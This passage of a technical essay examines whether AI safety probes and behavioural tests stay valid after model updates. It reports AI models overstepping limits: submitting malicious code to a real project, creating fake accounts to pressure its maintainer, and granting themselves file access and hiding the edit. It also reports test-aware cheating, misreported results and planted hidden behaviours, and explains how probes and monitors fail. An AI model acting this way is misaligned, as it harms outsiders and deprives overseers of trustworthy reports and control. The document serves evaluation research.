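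This happens because a flexible map mainly fits whatever varies most in the anchors. In ordinary sentences, 97% of the variation lay in a quarter of the directions. Ridge regression reproduced those directions at about 88% of their correct strength but shrank the quarter that varied least to about 12%, because errors there added almost nothing to the loss. Yet the probe for hard maths problems had about 40% of its strength outside the quarter that varied most.

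Suppose, for example, that a probe's direction is (1, 2), where the first coordinate is strong in the anchors and the second is weak. Multiplying the coordinates by 0.88 and 0.12 gives (0.88, 0.24), which is 48° away from the original direction. With the round clouds used earlier, this change in direction lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.83. A rotation would have kept both coordinates at full strength.

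Even with the rotation, the transferred probe was often far from parallel to the one fitted on the new model. For hard maths problems, their cosine was about 0.13, yet the transferred probe kept 95% of its above-chance performance. Tsatsos also found that, after distillation, the angle between directions was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

### A check that can fit anything

A sufficiently flexible map also makes a check pass on every model. A programmer could loosen the white-box test of `withdraw` in the same way to avoid repeatedly repairing it. The new test records every value in the program's memory and passes if some formula using those values separates withdrawals above the limit from those below it. The amount and the limit are always in memory, so such a formula always exists. The test never fails when someone rewrites the code, but it also passes the version that pays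 out any amount.

Refitting a probe carries this risk because a powerful enough probe can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. They fitted probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word a random label. If "dog" drew label 17, 17 was the right answer for "dog" in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them word by word.

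They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real and random labels its selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real labels. But the large network is almost as good at learning random labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what grammatical information ELMo encodes. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing two representations. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). An evaluator who refits a probe after an update could run the same control on both versions of the model to check whether the new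 one merely makes memorising easier.

A control task can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored 74% on random word labels, which made the method look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels don't guarantee that the model lacks the relevant information, because the labels depend on the word's identity, which a language model certainly represents.

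It therefore makes sense to design the control around the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control rewards detecting position by giving every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position can't be used to tell those activations apart. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

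### Looking for an algorithm inside a network

Causal abstraction could provide a more ambitious kind of portable check. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate steps, then tests whether some part of the network plays the role of each step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the framework as a theoretical foundation for research on models' mechanisms. Because the algorithm isn't defined in terms of a particular network's coordinates, it could specify how any model should work inside, including an updated one.

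Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example in which an algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if the two checks agree. In their network, one unit subtracts the second bit from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second. Both units set negative results to zero. Both are therefore zero exactly when the two bits are equal, so together they should correspond to the algorithm's first check.

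To test this, researchers run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is "no". They then run it on an input that starts 0, 1, copy the values of those two units, and paste them into the first run. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first check to "not equal", so the checks agree and the answer becomes "yes". The network's answer should also change to "yes". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree, which they call interchange-intervention accuracy.

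In a language model, an intermediate step is rarely confined to a few identifiable units. Researchers therefore learn an alignment map, a reversible function that converts an activation to new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates, then convert back. They usually train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm, which means they adjust the check to help the model pass.

If any map is allowed, the check becomes worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some alignment map then matches any network to any algorithm for the same task. They assume that:

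- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and after a swap output whatever activation produces the required answer.

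Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also succeeded on networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and the algorithm first determines whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a neural network as the map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, so a check with this map would have found the algorithm in the model before it had learned the task.

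Linear maps were a much better check. Their accuracy rose roughly with the model's own performance, although it was sometimes higher. Using test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences also revealed the weakness of the flexible maps, whose accuracy was then low.

Philosophers have met this problem in defining physical computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that in early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to those of the computation. Many philosophers then concluded from "triviality arguments" that the mapping needs stricter conditions, because without them almost any object would count as performing almost any computation.

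### Even a simple map can invent a feature

Restricting the map to rotations or linear functions reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a rule that English doesn't have, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are").

Suppose one coordinate of the activation records gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another determines the verb, which is plural if the number is positive. For two sentences with singular subjects, one about a man and one about a woman, the activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the model outputs "is" after both. If we rotate the axes by 45° and swap the coordinate along the diagonal, moving the value from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both of his numbers. This gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes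 "are". Gender doesn't affect the verb in the model's normal operation, but the swap makes it look as if it does because it changes both coordinates at once.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. In Pythia-1B, a rotation alone produced only part of the effect, but adding an arbitrary linear map on two coordinates produced a strong effect. They prove that parasite features can exist for linear maps and, under stricter conditions, for rotations.

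Nobody would believe the rule about gender, but the same fault can support a plausible claim. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. With the same kind of map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to store this carried one, since swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two-dimensional space that the map had found, accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model could evidently add without it. (Models sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence and not proof.)

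Sun and Toneva likewise treat a successful match between algorithm and network as necessary but not sufficient, and Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can match the same network. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), researchers can carry an exact match over to a model with changed coordinates, but exactness alone doesn't establish where in the network each step of the algorithm is represented.

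### What has to stay fixed

An evaluator who relaxes a check so that it still works after a model update has to keep the definition of the tested property fixed, or the check can no longer fail. The evaluator should settle this definition before looking at the new model. It must not depend on either model's coordinates, so it could be a set of labelled prompts or a written algorithm. If the property is a behaviour, the definition has to include a way of getting new labels from the new model, because the old labels describe the old model.

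The map should be as restricted as is practical, and it shouldn't be fitted to the result it is meant to produce. Procrustes meets both conditions, since it can't stretch anything and is fitted only to unlabelled anchors. An alignment map trained to make the network agree with the algorithm meets the first condition only if someone restricts it, and it never meets the second. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, restricting the map to a rotation also gave the best probe transfer.

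The evaluator also needs a control that should fail, suited to the kind of check. A refitted probe can be tested with random labels, and a rotation with anchors paired with the wrong partners, which ruined the probes when Duan tried it. Random weights exposed the flexible alignment maps, but they would not necessarily expose a parasite feature, which exploits directions that exist in a trained model. To detect that, Sutter, Yao and colleagues needed to test an algorithm that the model plainly doesn't follow, or to check whether deleting the supposed feature affected the model.

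## Do behavioural tests of a model escape the problem?

A behavioural test needs none of these safeguards because it doesn't rely on a map between models, which could be wrong. The evaluator gives a model a task and judges what it does, so the same test runs on a quantised model, a distilled one, or one that another company trained from scratch.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relied on this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's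 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models would do the same by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise specifies a permitted target, and another language model makes up the result of every command, so nothing reaches the real internet. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

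| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
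| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A single frozen probe could not have produced this comparison, because separately trained models don't share coordinates. But the percentages are harder to interpret than they seem.

### What the test prompts leave out

An evaluator can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it once. Alignment tests are harder, as UK AISI points out, because the evaluator has to find out whether the model will misbehave when it has the chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of conversations. The probability that $n$ independent test conversations all show no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Ten thousand clean conversations therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.03%. At a million conversations a day, the model could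 still misbehave in about 300 of them.

This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Evaluators improve their odds of seeing bad behaviour by trying to provoke it. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used about 2,100 written instructions to run about 4,100 investigations, most containing many conversations. But an audit like this mostly finds the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to look for.

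An audit can miss large differences between models. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, but in UK AISI's exercises Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often. (The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before finishing.) Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 included new scenarios about hacking beyond the permitted scope. As with the password test in SWE-bench, adding inputs can fix a behavioural test only once someone knows which inputs are missing.

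Long tasks are especially hard to cover with behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

Even with the right prompts, the evaluator needs a rule for judging the answers. MASK, a public test of honesty, measures whether a model contradicts its stated belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 scored worse on it than other recent Claude models because it more readily wrote falsehoods when its system prompt called for them, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning identified the claims as false but treated them as doing little harm. MASK counts this as dishonest, but a developer has to choose whether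 its specification treats it as lying or as writing what was requested.

### The test has couplings of its own

A behavioural test doesn't depend on a model's weights, but it does depend on the prompt, the tools, the length of the task and the scoring. Two simulations of out-of-scope hacking found very different amounts of improvement between the same two models. In UK AISI's simulation, the failure rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a 200-fold reduction. In Anthropic's own, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs to about 30%, less than a threefold reduction. The newer model did better in both, but the scenarios and definitions of failure differ, and someone who saw only one result would misjudge how settled the matter is.

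Smaller changes, such as different instructions, also affect how a model behaves. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, though it didn't stop. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's public chat site than without them. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to test the model alone or the product built on it.

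Scoring increasingly depends on other language models, which developers also replace. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run all their simulations, and a different model might have generated easier or harder obstacles. A grader can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, which would matter little unless two models' scores were very close.

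None of these couplings makes a test outdated merely because the weights have changed. An evaluator can also keep the prompts, tools and graders fixed while comparing two models, which removes much of the problem. But the evaluator can't keep fixed how a new model interprets the test.

### When the model recognises the test

How a model interprets its situation can distort a test's result in either direction. If it interprets its surroundings as simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the test may produce a false failure. If it interprets the situation as a test of its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test may produce a false pass.

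GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was true. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated while it was attacking a real project. Incorrect instructions can also cause this confusion. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

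The low rates for newer Claude models have the opposite weakness, because these models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing came from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests. They also don't show that recognition caused the fall, since the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many other ways.

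*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher who writes as peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that tests the effect more directly. Two Claude models received a task with a tempting way to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
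|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats about 40% less than the older one without the line, but seems to cheat 87% less with it. An evaluator whose prompt revealed the test in this way would greatly overestimate the improvement, even though the prompt and scoring were the same for both models. This is the closest a behavioural test comes to becoming outdated. The test worked about equally well with and without the line on the older model, but the newer model responded to the line differently.

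The experiment covers one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It measures what happens when a prompt tells the model it is being tested, not when the model works this out for itself. In the same project, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other environments. Where the grader reported cheating, the model had described numbers that differed from those in its code. Its account sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected faults in the grader. A grader that trusted the account would have wrongly passed the model.

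Counting how often models mention testing doesn't solve the problem, because they can recognise a test without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the Opus 4.6 system card, which reports that the model mentioned testing less than its predecessor did, but that other analysis suggested it could often tell tests from real use. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

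For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts from its audit. A second model then scored how strongly the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The share of transcripts with such a link was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly objects that this share doesn't measure how much the choices changed or whether they changed for better or worse. A direct measurement would compare the same task with and without the awareness. Evaluators can attempt that by changing the prompt, as peralice did, or by suppressing the relevant representation, which Anthropic tried on Mythos Preview. Suppression is a white-box method, so it again raises the question of whether the direction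 still matches its label.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0% in UK AISI's exercises. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work. If those reasons are genuine, making the attack easier should change GPT-5.5's behaviour more than Opus 5.5's. A test that records only whether an attack happened gives both models the same result.

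A model's written reasoning is itself an output and may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But evaluators can test an explanation of that behaviour without examining the model's internals, by changing what the model knows. Järviniemi and colleagues did this by replaying the July incident. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools or, in separate runs, asked it about the situation.

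After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Correcting the model's answers about the maintainer didn't stop the attacks, so a sincere mistake about whether the maintainer was real is a poor explanation for them. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too.

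The wording of the question affected part of this result. When the researchers asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had answered yes. The gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Experiments of this kind can rule out some causes, but they don't show what the model represents while it acts. Lying is the hardest case, because a lie differs from an honest mistake in what the speaker believes. MASK detects a model that changes its answer under pressure, but not one that tells the same lie with or without pressure.

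Internal evidence can help show why a model took an action. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file that it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the code it had used and described this as tidying up. The output showed the removal but not its purpose. Anthropic found that representations labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into English described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The labels and the translation agree, but they aren't independent evidence, since both come from the model's activations and both could reflect the situation's resemblance to a cover-up.

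### The argument over access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems that one with access to the weights, activations and gradients could find. (A gradient shows how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.) An auditor with this access can search more efficiently for prompts that break a model's safeguards, fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability is still there, and study its internal representations. They also called for access to training data and documentation, which can suggest what to test for.

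Among white-box tests, only those that study a model's representations are fragile under retraining. An attack that uses gradients to find a prompt is still judged by the model's answer, much as a programmer can read code to choose an input and then check only the output. After an update, the old prompts may no longer work, but the auditor can run the search again on the new weights and judge the results by the same standard. So a large part of the case for giving auditors access to model internals holds even if retraining makes every existing probe unreliable.

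Relying on internals is hardest to justify when a check finds nothing. If a probe detects no deception, the model may be honest, the probe may be out of date, or the model may never have represented deception in the form the probe detects. Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable guarantees but is worth using alongside behavioural methods, which also have serious limits. Developers also object to sharing weights with outsiders because somebody could steal them. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce this risk.

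How much an imperfect internal check adds to behavioural tests depends on whether both miss the same models. Suppose the behavioural tests miss 20% of badly behaved models and the internal check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 10%. If the internal check misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the combined figure stays at 20%. An internal check is well suited to catching a model that conceals its aims in what it writes but not in its internals. It is poorly suited to catching a danger that nobody thought of, because testers may have neither a prompt to elicit it nor a label to detect it.

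### How Anthropic uses internal checks

Anthropic's recent system cards show this combination in practice. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder (the kind of tool that put Mythos Preview's cleanup into English) to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

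Some of the patterns are directly relevant to behavioural tests. In one, the model privately treated a request as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In another, it wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readings suggested it had already decided. The tool also described a long emotional-support conversation as a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the answers mentioned grading. Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

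This does not amount to a general clearance of the released model, for two reasons. The activations came from an early snapshot, whereas the other tests in the card used the final snapshots unless the card said otherwise. The investigator also worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. That is a sensible way to explain known bad behaviour, but it gives the tool little chance to discover bad behaviour that looks innocent from outside, which is one of the main reasons to want internal checks.

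The card discusses this work under the reliability of its alignment assessment, which is only one part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Besides the assessment, it bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and knowledge of how Anthropic trained its current models. Anthropic relies on monitoring and other protections to limit the harm if these arguments are wrong. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

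No published formula turns this evidence into a rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's risk categories are "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Anthropic said it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026 because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, which were failures of behaviour. The estimate was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, the model with the 43% score for letting awareness of a test affect its choices.

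## What should an evaluator do when the model changes?

Suppose a company runs an open chat model, version 1, and screens every request with a probe that detects harmful ones. It then fine-tunes the model on its customer-support conversations to produce version 2, and wants to know whether the probe still works.

Duan proposes revalidating probes after any fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to have failed, then trying a label-free repair and refitting any that are still stale. The procedure below adds steps suggested by the other experiments. Nobody has tested all the steps together, so their order and the amounts of data are partly matters of judgement.

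### Before the update

The company first needs a definition of harm that doesn't depend on any model. It might define a request as harmful if a full answer would meaningfully help someone injure people, steal from them or break into their computers. People then use this definition to label a set of requests, and those labels will still be right for version 2.

The collection should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a probe fitted without them can easily learn to detect wording instead of harm. For the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled such requests, including one to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

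Measuring a false-alarm rate near 1% takes many harmless prompts. If 20 out of 2,000 set off an alarm, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Suppose the company sets aside 2,000 harmless prompts for choosing thresholds, and another 2,000 harmless and 400 harmful ones for testing. It must not use any of them to fit the probe or fine-tune the model.

The company should also record everything that affects the probe's score: the exact weights and their precision, the chat template and system prompt, the layer, the token position, the scaling and the probe's coefficients. It should keep a copy of version 1 in case it needs Duan's label-free repair. For a probe that screens requests, the best-supported token position is the last token of the request, where the probes of Cao and colleagues lost almost no performance across 138 fine-tunes.

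A threshold is a number on version 1's scale, so the company also needs to record the rule that produced it. Google's rule was to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation prompts. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The same rule might give a different threshold for a new model, but the new threshold would reflect the same priorities.

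### How much to recheck

How much work is worthwhile depends on the type of update. In a spot check, the company runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the new model at the old threshold. In a full revalidation, it uses the whole test set, and also sets a new threshold, fits a new probe for comparison and runs the controls described below.

| Change | What to do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Spot check | Duan found big drops in 1.9% of cells |
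| Merging an adapter that the company has already checked | Spot check | Median difference in AUC of zero between merged and separate adapters |
| New chat template or system prompt | Remeasure recall and false alarms | Truth probes did worse in some prompt formats; partly judgement |
| LoRA or QLoRA | Full revalidation | Big drops in 43% to 54% of cells |
| Full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Full revalidation | Mostly judgement, since results are mixed or few |
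| New base model | Refit the probe | Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates |

The company's update is a fine-tune, so it needs full revalidation, although its training data covers harmless subject matter. Even training on harmless data damaged some of Cao and colleagues' probes.

A developer with dozens of probes could use Duan's predictor to decide which to test first, though Duan warns that it can't replace the tests. For a new base model, a developer without the original labelled prompts could fall back on a rotation or on angles to anchors. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probes that use these angles also hold up better than ordinary probes when a developer updates the same model.

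### Measuring the old probe on the new model

Suppose the probe's scores follow bell curves, and the company gets these results:

| Model | Probe | Threshold | AUC | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Old | Old | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Version 2 | Old | Old | 0.976 | 0.2% | 45% |
| Version 2 | Old | New | 0.976 | 1.0% | 68% |
| Version 2 | Refitted | New | 0.982 | 1.0% | 74% |

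The AUC has barely changed, but the old probe now misses more than half of the harmful requests. It also raises fewer false alarms, so anyone who only counted user complaints might think the update had improved the probe. In this example, most of the loss occurs because all the scores fell. A new threshold recovers 23 of the 30 lost percentage points, and refitting the probe recovers another 6.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Duan's harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUC across all updates, while their recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. This difference is the best argument for measuring recall at the threshold in use.

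The company has labels, so it may as well refit the probe. Refitting catches 24 more of the 400 harmful prompts (6%) than a new threshold alone. That gain is small, so before treating it as real, the company should count how many prompts only the refitted probe catches and how many only the old probe with the new threshold catches.

### A baseline, a control and a test of use

The company next fits a word-counting classifier on the same prompts. Suppose it catches 30% of the harmful test prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, well below the refitted probe's 74%. If it had caught 70%, the company would need harder prompts. The classifier doesn't use either version of the model, so the company has to compute this baseline only once for each test set.

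A refitted probe also needs a control task. The company could assign each topic in the collection a random label, give every request on that topic the same label, and fit another probe to those labels. If that probe does almost as well as the real one, the real one may be recognising topics rather than harm. This method adapts Hewitt and Liang's, which assigns random labels to words. Using topics instead reflects a judgement that they are the likely shortcut.

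To check that version 2 still refuses harmful requests, the company should send it the 400 harmful prompts and grade the answers, because the probe alone is not enough evidence. To find out whether the probe's direction influences refusals, the company can remove that direction from the activations and see whether refusals fall more than when it removes a random direction.

### Planting a fault to test the check

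Labelled prompts can test a probe that classifies prompts. They are less useful for testing a check on a whole model, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or has no hidden loyalty, because the evaluator needs some models that should fail the check. As in mutation testing, the evaluator can create one by training a copy of the new model to have the unwanted property, then test whether the check detects it.

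In the example, the company could train one copy of version 2 on a few hundred answers that comply with harmful requests, and another on the same number of ordinary conversations. A check of whether the model refuses should fail the compliant copy and pass the ordinary one. Without the ordinary copy, the company couldn't tell whether the check had detected the loss of refusal or would fail after any fine-tuning. Based on Cao and colleagues' results, a probe at the last token of the request would probably pass both copies, so it couldn't serve as evidence of refusal, even if it screens requests well.

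The company should make the altered copies from version 2. If it tested the check only on altered copies of version 1, it would have to assume that the result carried over to version 2, which is the assumption it is trying to avoid.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that gave nothing away or by using KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

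An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

White-box tools helped much less. On average, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate unrevealing answers. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty lowered overall success the most, to 22.3%, partly because it often produced false confessions.

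The feature dictionary provided little benefit on any type of model. The interpretability company Goodfire had released it for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, before Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours, so the experiment applied a frozen dictionary to retrained models. That may have contributed to the poor result, but the experiment didn't test its effect separately. The investigator also failed to follow up good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, the dictionary showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions. The dictionary did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though two of the prompting tools reached 15.

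The detection rates therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tools. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model that is more than a year old, and a stronger one might make better use of activations.

Earlier exercises used human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams in a 2025 exercise found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In another exercise that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. So the advantage of prompting in *AuditBench* may not extend to every kind of hidden behaviour.

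Planting a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, based on Qwen3-14B. To qualify, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower bound of the 95% interval for its lead over the unaltered Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 qualified. The other six resemble mutants that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and an evaluator who counted them as misses would wrongly fault the check for not finding behaviour that was hardly present. The company should therefore run behavioural tests to confirm that its compliant copy follows the rules.

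### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues concede this about their own models, each of which was narrowly fine-tuned for one behaviour. Earlier work found that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed gradually over months of reinforcement learning could be spread much more widely.

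The *AuditBench* results support the concern, because detection depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If two methods of planting can differ by that much, the detection rate for a natural behaviour could easily fall outside that range. A natural behaviour could also be easier to find, since a model that nobody had trained to hide it might reveal it when questioned.

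So a check that misses planted behaviours is clearly faulty, but catching them is only a minimum requirement. Mutation testing has a similar limit: a test suite that catches every changed `<=` may still not reveal that the programmer misunderstood the bank's rule. The evaluator can reduce the problem by planting the same behaviour in several ways and reporting the worst detection rate as well as the average, but has to judge how many ways are enough.

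### What happened to Google's probes under change

Google's probes for Gemini, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, are the best-documented case of probes in a product. The main experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* keep the monitored model fixed and change the prompts, and this alone made some probes fail.

A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks that researchers inserted into very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging explains the difference, because a harmful request of 20 tokens contributes only about 0.002% of the score in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of those in long prompts.

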